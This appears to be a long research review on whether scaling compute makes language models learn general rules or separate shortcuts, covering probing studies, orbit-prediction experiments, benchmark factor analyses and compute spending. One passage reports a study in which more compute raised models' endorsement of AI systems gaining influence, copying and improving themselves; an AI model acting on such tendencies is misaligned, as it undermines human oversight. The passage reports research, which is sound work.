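Language models trained on ordinary text also develop repeating patterns in their representations of numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the vectors that models look up for the numbers 0 to 999 before any further calculation. They used a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a pattern repeats at each interval. They found peaks at intervals of 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and some much simpler word representations from before the transformer. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the text had the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

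A peak may therefore reflect only frequency. To test whether the representations contained anything useful for arithmetic, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from a network's activations. The probe had to predict from a number's vector whether the number was odd or even, or what its last digit was. The networks below all had about 300 million parameters and trained on the same 10 billion tokens. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

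| Source of the number representation | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent network) | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | about 0 | about 0 |
| Frequency counts only | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM failed even though its peak at an interval of 10 was larger than the transformer's. A simplified version of an example in the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose a network places each number on a line at A times its last digit plus B times the digits before it, so that 473 is at 3A + 47B. If A is 1 and B is 0.001, all the numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.1, well away from those ending in 4. If B is 1 instead, they spread from 3 to 102 and overlap with numbers ending in other digits. The peak at 10 is equally high in both cases because it depends only on A.

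Fu and colleagues then replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies. The peaks remained, but the probe's score fell to chance. Moving strings of numbers into unrelated passages also lowered the score substantially. So the transformer had learned something from how numbers occur with particular words and with one another. Similarity between separate models can also mislead, since two networks can have the same peaks when only one of them separates odd numbers from even ones.

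In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced how Llama 3 and other open models answer simple arithmetic questions, and they found no single procedure. Each neuron in a small set responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and made the matching answers more likely. No neuron was reliable alone, but together they usually produced the right answer. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

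Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model made by their company, Anthropic, adds numbers using something between a rule and a set of heuristics. They built a more readable substitute for the network out of features, then traced how the features influenced one another. For 36 + 59, some features estimated the rough size of the sum. Others responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and gave the sum's last digit, 5. Together they produced 95. The last-digit features also became active in texts that weren't about arithmetic but where the next number depended on a sum.

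This method differs from both the schoolbook method and a table of memorised sums. The last-digit part works for any two numbers with those endings, so it is a small rule that holds in new cases. The rough estimate is more like a shortcut and probably gets less reliable as the numbers get longer. A model can evidently combine the two in a single answer, so whether it "really" adds may not be a yes-or-no question.

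### A model that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later found a law of force that explained the ellipses and applied to many other things. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits would likewise get from accurate predictions to the law behind them.

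They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions either every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position, much as a language model predicts the next word. On solar systems it had never seen, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the last position.

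The researchers then trained the network a little further (fine-tuning) to give the force on each planet instead of its next position. Newton's law says that this force is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. A network that had been using this law to predict orbits should need only a few examples to start reporting the force. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

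They repeated the test with about 10,000 simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that matches a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different nonsensical formulas. Three didn't involve distance, and one of those made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). The data were sufficient to find the right answer. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it was applied to a simple method that copies from the most similar known cases and had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

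A more general test gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned the network separately on 100 tiny datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' true state. If the network had been working from that state, it should have given similar answers for moments with similar states each time. Often it didn't, and it sometimes gave similar answers for moments with very different states. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* summarises the study's answer to that question as "not so much".

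An experiment with Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs, suggests why a network might predict so well without learning the law. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on lists of moves, and the networks' top choices were legal more than 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to draw the board, it often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The network had apparently kept only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

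The transformer trained to predict moves had still learned something useful about the board. The researchers trained transformers to say which player had more discs, a task that wasn't part of the original training. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves got 96% right, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

### Did fine-tuning erase the law?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but without fine-tuning it, and trained only a linear probe to read the force from its activations. The table compares the methods on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

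| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

After full fine-tuning, the deeper layers held less information about speed and distance, though information about mass survived. Internò and colleagues attribute the loss to every star in the fine-tuning data having the same mass, which let the network do the task without the quantities it had encoded before. A formula fitted to their probe's output contained a 1/r² term, but added it to a remainder that depended on distance and mass. Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses, so the formula was at best an approximation of it.

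Narrow fine-tuning data can't explain the whole failure. It could explain the result on our own solar system, where the data included only one star and so only one stellar mass. But Vafa and colleagues also ran the test on 10,000 systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and the formulas were still wrong.

Vafa and colleagues had also anticipated the use of probes. A probe can show that a network's activations contain enough information to calculate the force, but many other quantities may be just as easy to read, and the probe doesn't show which of them the network uses. The two groups partly measure different things. Internò and colleagues show that information about force is present in the activations, while Vafa and colleagues show that the network doesn't use it when learning something new. The second finding matters more for whether a model will apply a law to unfamiliar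 problems.

### Kepler's answer was good enough

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the network failed to learn Newton's law and attribute the failure to choices in its design. Gravitational force depends on distance, so the network can't calculate it without measuring distance accurately. But the network represents each coordinate with 7,000 separate tokens, and it has to learn from the data which of them stand for neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues found that the model Vafa's team had released learned this only partly. The best linear estimate of position from its tokens accounted for 86% of the variation in true position, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

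Liu and colleagues therefore gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the training inputs trained the networks to correct them. The networks then predicted orbits well, but they used Kepler's method, fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing the curve.

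Newton's approach appeared only when the researchers cut the number of earlier positions the network could use from 100 to 2. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which together with the force determine where it goes next. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear probe could account for.

| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
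|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The networks with a context of 100 positions made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise, while calculating one step at a time lets errors accumulate. This counts against the claim that a lower loss indicates deeper structure, since the networks with the lower error had the less fundamental description.

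The table also weakens Internò and colleagues' case. Their probe's correlation of 0.91 means it accounted for about 83% of the variation in force. Liu and colleagues' probe reached about 90% in a network that was fitting ellipses. The set-ups differ, but a score that high evidently doesn't show that a network has learned Newton's law rather than Kepler's.

The orbit model's narrow training data seems a more serious limitation than its small size, which people often object to. By the usual formula, training the model took at most about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of planets on one another, so every orbit in the main experiment was an ellipse and Kepler's laws described the data completely. Learning Newton's law would have used some of the model's resources without saving any elsewhere, and the same would have been true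 of a larger network trained on the same orbits. Ellipses would no longer have been enough if the data had included planets disturbing each other's orbits, comets that pass close to Jupiter, or falling apples.

### Tests on larger models

Vafa and colleagues also tested three large commercial models trained on general text: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet, along with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. They didn't tell the models that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models can state Newton's law, so they presumably failed to recognise that it applied. The test was very small and used models from 2025, so it is a poor guide to current ones.

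Video models offer a more careful test of physics at a larger scale. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each of six existing video generators a little further on 5,206 short videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training rewarded the models only for reproducing the videos. Before this training, none of them could produce a normal swing.

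The researchers tested whether the models then followed three increasingly subtle laws. First, a hanging object swings most when the ceiling shakes at the object's natural rhythm, and all six models reproduced this. Second, a rigid rod keeps the object on a circle, so the object must rise at both ends of each swing. Five models got this right. Third, wide swings take longer than narrow ones. A 60° swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10° swing, and the same five models reproduced this difference when given two seconds of earlier motion. This effect is easy to miss because it accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos.

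When the models were given only a still image of a lamp held out at 60°, just one generated video of it swinging with the right period, and only in three of four attempts. Another, HunyuanVideo, showed the lamp frozen in mid-air. But when HunyuanVideo was given two seconds of video ending with the lamp in the same position, it showed the lamp swinging correctly. It could reproduce the law but couldn't infer from one image how the lamp should move. A model can therefore fail a test of a rule because it misinterprets its input, which may also have happened when the three commercial models were tested on orbits.

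Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in unseen cases, whatever happens inside the network. By that standard, five of the six models learned a rule that the training barely rewarded. But the models had different designs and earlier training, and the study didn't vary the size of any one model. It also trained them on a few thousand videos of one kind of motion, so the result doesn't show that ordinary video training teaches the laws of pendulums.

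### Good output from a disorderly network

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that a network can produce perfect output even when its internal representation is disorganised, a condition they call fractured entangled representation. They compared tiny networks that each draw a single picture by giving the colour at every point. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the others in the usual way to draw the same pictures.

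The two kinds of network produced nearly identical images but worked very differently. In a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one parameter could open the mouth or make an eye wink and leave the rest of the face intact. In the network trained in the usual way, changing a parameter distorted the skull in ways that didn't correspond to any of its parts. This network had no single representation of the face's symmetry and drew the two sides more or less separately.

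If large language models were like this inside, extra compute might add more patches without uniting them into rules. Kumar and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis, but their experiment can't settle it, because a network trained to draw one skull gains nothing from learning that faces are symmetrical, just as a network trained only on ellipses gains nothing from learning Newton's law. Language models learn from much more varied material, where knowledge that serves many purposes is more useful. The experiment does show that good predictions alone are weak evidence that a network is orderly inside.

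### What changes with size

The most direct evidence that larger models share more structure comes from how they process different languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same features for smallness and opposites activated features for largeness, which the model then turned into a word in the right language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word similar to "small" instead, so the shared features helped to produce the answer.

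The researchers also gave the model paragraphs with their translations and counted how many features were active in both versions. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. We would expect this if larger models replaced separate French and Chinese versions of an idea with a common one. But the comparison covers only two models from one company, and they may have differed in more than size. The count also depends on how finely the researchers' method divides each model's activity into features.

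*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found that they formed representations shared across languages even when no language dominated the training text. Models therefore don't share representations merely because they are trained mostly on English and translate everything into it, though the mixture of languages could still affect how much they share.

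*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) covered a much wider range of sizes and found more similarity than difference between small and large models. It used more than 1,400 versions of models saved during training, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and compared their predictions with those of n-gram models, which only count how often short sequences of words occur. All the models, including two designs other than the transformer, went through the same phases. Their predictions first resembled word frequencies, then counts of word pairs, then counts of longer sequences up to five words.

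Word frequency, counts of five-word sequences and similarity in meaning to the preceding words together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words. Models could still have learned deeper rules, because the test used words in single sentences, where a few preceding words often provide most of the information useful for prediction. It left out mysteries and long arguments, where a deeper rule might matter. Such cases are also rare enough to fit easily within the remaining 2%. And a model that had learned the rules of grammar would agree with the counts most of the time, because the people who wrote the text followed the same rules.

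The predictions of larger models did move further from the simplest counts during training than those of smaller models. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may have to keep relying on short sequences, while larger ones have room to learn more complex relations between words. Those relations could be rules or just longer and rarer phrases.

Model size seems to matter little for number representations. Fu and colleagues report that a probe could read a number's last digit, and whether the number was odd or even, almost perfectly in models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters. A small transformer with suitable training has these features, but an LSTM with 300 million parameters doesn't learn them from the same text. The optimiser also made a difference.

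Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about position. In a simplified task with one coordinate, they measured how well a network's tokens formed a map of space. Widening the token vectors beyond about eight numbers barely helped. More data helped, but their fitted formula implies that cutting the number of tokens used for the coordinate to an eighth improves the map as much as training on eleven times as much data. *NewtPhys* (2026) found that vision models with stronger representations were generally better at estimating the forces in a scene, but the training task also mattered. A model trained to judge depth did better than others with a similar design.

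These comparisons give some evidence that larger models share more of what they know, but very little that size alone leads them to learn rules instead of shortcuts. Whether a network learned a rule depended more on what it had to predict, how it received its inputs and how long it trained. None of the studies trained one design at many sizes on data that a shortcut couldn't fully explain and then tested each size for the same rule. A new version of the orbit experiment could do this by adding planets that pull on one another and repeating the force test on networks from a few million to several billion parameters.

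## Does compute raise one general ability or many separate ones?

Studying single networks reveals little about what changes with compute, so many researchers compare the test scores of finished models. If extra compute helps models find structure that many tasks share, a model that improves at mathematics should usually improve at programming and history as well. Scores on different tests do rise together, even more closely than people's scores do. But this could also happen if more compute raised many unrelated abilities at once.

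### Reducing a table of scores to one number

Suppose four models take three tests and get these (invented) scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 70 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises such a table with as few numbers per model as possible. It rescales the columns to have the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of columns that differs most between models, called the first component. Here the weights are 0.64 for mathematics, 0.55 for programming and 0.53 for history, so the first component is close to a plain average of the three tests. It ranks the models in the order A, B, C, D and accounts for 80% of the variance, the total variation in the rescaled scores.

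The next component must be uncorrelated with the first. For this table, it adds programming scores, subtracts history scores, gives mathematics almost no weight, and accounts for another 19% of the variance. It reflects that C is better at programming, and B at history, than their general levels suggest.

The first component is large whenever the tests correlate with one another. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, its share of the variance is

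(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Ten tests with correlations of 0.5 therefore give a share of 55%. Random scores also produce a first component somewhat larger than the others, so researchers often compare their results with those from random or shuffled tables, a check called parallel analysis.

Psychologists have studied this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that general intelligence, or g, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's test scores.

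### The general component rises with compute

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied PCA to the scores of 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that a developer trained in much the same way at different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

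All eight benchmarks had positive weights on the first component, ranging from 0.55 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 0.08 for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The second component mainly contrasted mathematics and programming with common sense, and the third mostly reflected programming.

Ruan and colleagues then compared the components with training compute. Their formula for a model in family f is

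S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

where S is the model's list of component scores, C is its compute, and θ_f and ν_f are constants for that family. For the first component, a straight line fitted each family with an R² above 0.9, meaning that it explained over 90% of the variation between models in the family. Tenfold more compute added 0.52 to the component in the Llama 2 family but only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from Meta. The researchers called such formulas observational scaling laws because they come from existing models, so nobody has to train new ones.

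These fits are better evidence about compute than a comparison of models from different years. The method and data stay roughly the same within a family, so a developer's later improvements can't explain the trend. The high R² values are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because Llama 2 contributes only three models, and three rising points often lie close to a line. The second and third components also generally changed linearly with the logarithm of compute. More compute therefore changed several components at once, in proportions that differed between families, and the general component changed the most.

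Ruan and colleagues also used the components to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps. Their prediction, based on models weaker than GPT-3.5, was accurate. Programming ability mattered most, so a model's general ability alone would have left out important information.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Old benchmarks become too easy for new models, and few models have been tested on every benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index lists 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method, which resembles the item response theory examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

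Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but α_b is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

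Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores. Because some models have been tested on several benchmarks, the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also adjusts multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero, as its *Included benchmarks* explains.

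The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so any relationship between ECI and compute comes from the scores. However, the formula assumes a single dimension by giving each model only one capability value, so a steadily rising ECI can't show that one ability exists. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for subjects such as mathematics and software engineering, but it rescales them to the same level as the general index. *Domain-specific ECI* warns that they can't show whether mathematics has improved at the same rate as the general index.

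Epoch AI has evidence that a single dimension approximates models' abilities well. Across 15 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, which Epoch AI says will rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

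### What is left after the first dimension

Studies of other collections of models also find a large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac, whose study Krakauer cites, put the share at about 66% across 591 models. They described the factor as general achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

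The first component accounted for a smaller share of the variance, about half, in the more varied set of tests behind the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The second component was only borderline significant. It had positive weights for tests of using computers and completing office tasks, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

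Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. He had complete scores on five benchmarks for 19 models, and the first component of these scores accounted for 90% of the variance. He subtracted each benchmark's average trend over time, leaving how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, so models that were ahead on one benchmark tended to be ahead on the others. A general ability could explain this, but so could some developers having more compute than others at the same date.

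Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening as developers specialise. Its share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released over the following six months. But both groups are very small, and the drop could partly reflect higher scores. The average rose from 59% to 80%, and correlations can fall when scores cluster near the top of a test. Among four later models, a second component seemed to separate reasoning from recall, but four is too few to test this.

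He also reports that most correlations turned negative after he removed the first component, averaging −0.24, and sees this as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. But the average would be about −0.25 even without trade-offs. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and five quantities with equal variance that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

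Model size explains part of the general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard of open models. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by the number of parameters. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a proxy for model size.

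Kearns's own model adds size as a cause of ability and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve. It produced two large factors in place of the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The choice of curve therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and the number of general abilities in such an analysis depends partly on how researchers convert scores into ability.

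Larger models did better across most of the tasks. That effect of size is part of what compute does, so it matters here, even though a psychologist might want to remove it before measuring ability. Compute also affects the correlation of 0.48 that remains after size is removed, since two models of the same size can train on very different amounts of text.

### Which gaps close with scale?

Existing models differ in more than compute, so comparisons between them always mix its effect with others. Held, Hall and colleagues (*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, 2025) avoided much of this problem by training 255 models themselves with matched compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. They trained 85 on each of three collections of text: openly licensed material, filtered web pages, and a mixture of web pages and machine-written paraphrases. They measured how gaps in performance between kinds of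 test text changed with compute.

If the error on each kind of text follows a power law in compute F, so does the ratio of two such errors:

G(F) = γF^Δβ

Here γ reflects the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. A negative Δβ means the kind of text with the higher error is catching up. With the mixed collection, for example, as compute increased a hundredfold, the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61 and the loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56. The ratio of the two losses fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which gives a Δβ of about −0.05.

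Gaps between academic subjects in MMLU narrowed with all three collections. With the openly licensed text, the humanities began 29% behind science and mathematics, and every subject group ended within 5%. With the filtered web pages, the humanities gap shrank only from 21% to 12%.

The models improved on all the national varieties of written English, but not equally. The table shows how each variety's gap with American English changed for every tenfold increase in compute.

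| Variety | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Canada | narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Singapore | changed by 0.1% or less |
| Nigeria | widened by 0.3 to 0.8% |
| Sri Lanka | widened by 0.5 to 0.9% |

Across ten varieties of English, the models improved faster on those with more English speakers online, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84. This suggests that a model needs enough examples of a variety to learn its distinctive features, even if it knows general English well. But when Held and colleagues trained a model of fixed size on more text, it improved on all the varieties together and the gaps between them stayed the same. The gaps changed when they trained larger models on a fixed amount of text. Larger models may have room for patterns specific to one variety but learn them only when the text contains enough examples.

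Some tendencies don't rise with compute. The researchers tested how much probability models gave to statements endorsing risky behaviour by AI systems. More compute raised the probability of statements endorsing AI systems gaining influence, improving themselves and copying themselves. For statements endorsing scheming or resisting correction, more compute had little effect or lowered the probability.

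The largest of these models used about a six-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, so the trends could change at commercial scale. A variety that is rare in the training text might fall behind at first and catch up once a model has learned most of the common patterns.

### A common factor without a common ability

Even in people, test scores can correlate without a general ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that each mental test draws on a sample of many small, independent abilities, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. If there are 100 independent skills and each test uses 60 of them at random, two tests share about 36 skills and their scores have a correlation of about 0.6. With ten such tests, the first component accounts for about 64% of the variance, close to the figure Ilić and Gignac found for language models. In mutualism, another theory that Krakauer describes,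 separate abilities become correlated because they help one another develop.

If researchers vary only compute and every score rises with it, PCA will find one dominant component, because all the scores depend on a single number. This would happen even if a language model learned each ability separately, with no overlapping skills. In the quantization model, for instance, a larger network has more separate skills. The fits within model families therefore show that compute raises many scores, but not that it does so through one mechanism.

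The companies with the most compute also tend to have better data and more elaborate post-training, and they want their models to do well at everything. Epoch AI describes two extremes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve all of them together. In a "contingent" world, developers do separate work for each ability, and scores rise together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

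Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agents that write software, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a borderline result, and a strong general ability could still exist alongside some specialisation.

Benchmark scores may also correlate partly because the tests are similar. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor, but also a correlation between MMLU and GSM8K beyond what that factor explains, which it attributes to the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. Test format also affects scores. In Held and colleagues' checks on MMLU, the best accuracy was 82.0% when models chose between lettered options and 57.7% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the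 answers as continuations of the question. If several benchmarks use lettered options, learning to handle that format could raise scores on all of them without any gain in knowledge. These similarities are unlikely to explain everything, given how strongly coding and mathematics scores correlate.

### Telling the explanations apart

A controlled experiment could test whether models have one general ability or many separate ones by changing the training data for one subject only. Developers would train several models with the same compute and post-training, but replace some of the ordinary text with mathematics in half of them. The added mathematics should also improve legal reasoning or planning if the models have a general ability, but only mathematics and closely related subjects if their abilities are separate. Repeating the experiment at several compute budgets would show whether models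 trained with more compute transfer more of what they learn to other subjects, as we would expect if compute uncovers shared structure.

Researchers could test whether scores on different tasks rise together mostly because developers also spend more on data and post-training. They would hold both fixed and vary only compute, as Held and colleagues did for pretraining. If the other spending were the main cause, the scores should then rise together much less. In that experiment, scores on MMLU's academic subjects did rise together, which counts against this explanation for those subjects. The result doesn't show whether the subjects share a mechanism, because the training text covered all of them.

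New tests would help with both problems. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark whose questions models can't have seen in training, then checking whether its scores follow the general component. A strong correlation would be hard to explain by separate work on each task. But outsiders don't know what commercial models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the apparent exceptions may be unrepresentative.

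Researchers could also look for a shared mechanism directly, using the methods that revealed shared features across languages. They would suppress the features a model uses for one kind of problem and measure how much its performance drops on other kinds. If suppressing features for keeping track of quantities harmed physics, accounting and programming alike, those tasks would share part of their mechanism. Repeating the test on models of several sizes would show whether sharing increases with compute.

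Epoch AI points out that even if models have many separate abilities rather than one general one, developers with enough money could keep raising every score by collecting the right data for each task and buying the compute to use it. But they would get little help from generalisation, so they would have to pay for each improvement separately.

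## How much progress was bought with compute, and how much came from new ideas?

If language models have many separate abilities, developers have to pay for each improvement. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent a combined total of more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Only part of this pays for training, because the same data centres also run finished models for customers, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses.

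Training compute has grown even faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for the models that use the most. If that continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today.

### The argument from spending

Some critics take these sums as a sign that the field has relied on money rather than insight. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, a post from early 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI two colossally expensive failed experiments. He judged Meta's latest model good but not great, and Musk had just conceded that xAI was "not built right first time around". Marcus concluded that more compute and data won't lead to AGI. He wants researchers to work instead on explicit models of the world and on neurosymbolic systems,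 which combine neural networks with symbols and rules.

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Hanna and the linguist Bender (2025) ask why investors supply the money. They argue that AGI has no precise meaning and that its promise helps companies attract capital and avoid accountability. Their examples include a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Their argument is about motives, so it could be right regardless of what the compute has achieved.

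According to a 2026 paper by Joshua Gans, cited in the trade magazine R&D World, scaling raises a system's average reliability but doesn't change how unevenly it performs across tasks. This result is a theorem that depends on its assumptions, and the evidence is mixed. In experiments by Held and colleagues, extra compute narrowed the performance gaps between academic subjects but widened some gaps between national varieties of English.

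If spending alone determined model quality, Marcus's examples, Meta and xAI, should have had the best models. Their disappointing results suggest that data, technique and management also matter a good deal, which is a different criticism of scaling. Two companies are also too few to show how much compute contributes on average.

### The bitter lesson

The same history can support the opposite conclusion. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation worked best "by a large margin". He explains that researchers tend to work as if the available compute were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of a problem, which helps for a while. Then compute gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it outperforms theirs.

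Games provide the best-known examples. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching an enormous number of moves on specialized hardware. The Go program AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero surpassed it by learning only from playing itself.

On this reading, a method that keeps improving as compute grows is itself the important idea. In the same essay, Sutton recommends that researchers stop building in their own notions of space, objects or symmetry, and build in only methods that can find such complexity themselves. This advice is close to the view that compute lets a network discover deeper structure, but Sutton bases it on which methods have succeeded, and a program can succeed without discovering anything deep.

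Sutton's explanation also covers only part of the recent growth in compute, because it relies on the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. Compute that grows fivefold every year would grow nearly ten millionfold in that time. Even if the price of AI computation has fallen much faster than by half every two years, most of the difference must come from larger budgets, and Sutton's argument doesn't imply that budgets will keep growing.

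### Dividing the credit among 809 models

The most direct attempt to measure compute's contribution comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. They then fitted this regression:

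ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score after a correction for guessing, and C is its training compute. The term δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures methods that spread through the whole field. The term ν depends on the developer, so it captures the developer's own techniques, its "secret sauce". The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model.

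The left side is the log-odds of the score. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 73% has 1, and a score of 88% has 2. Using log-odds accounts for the test's maximum score, since a model that already scores 90% can't gain another 20 points.

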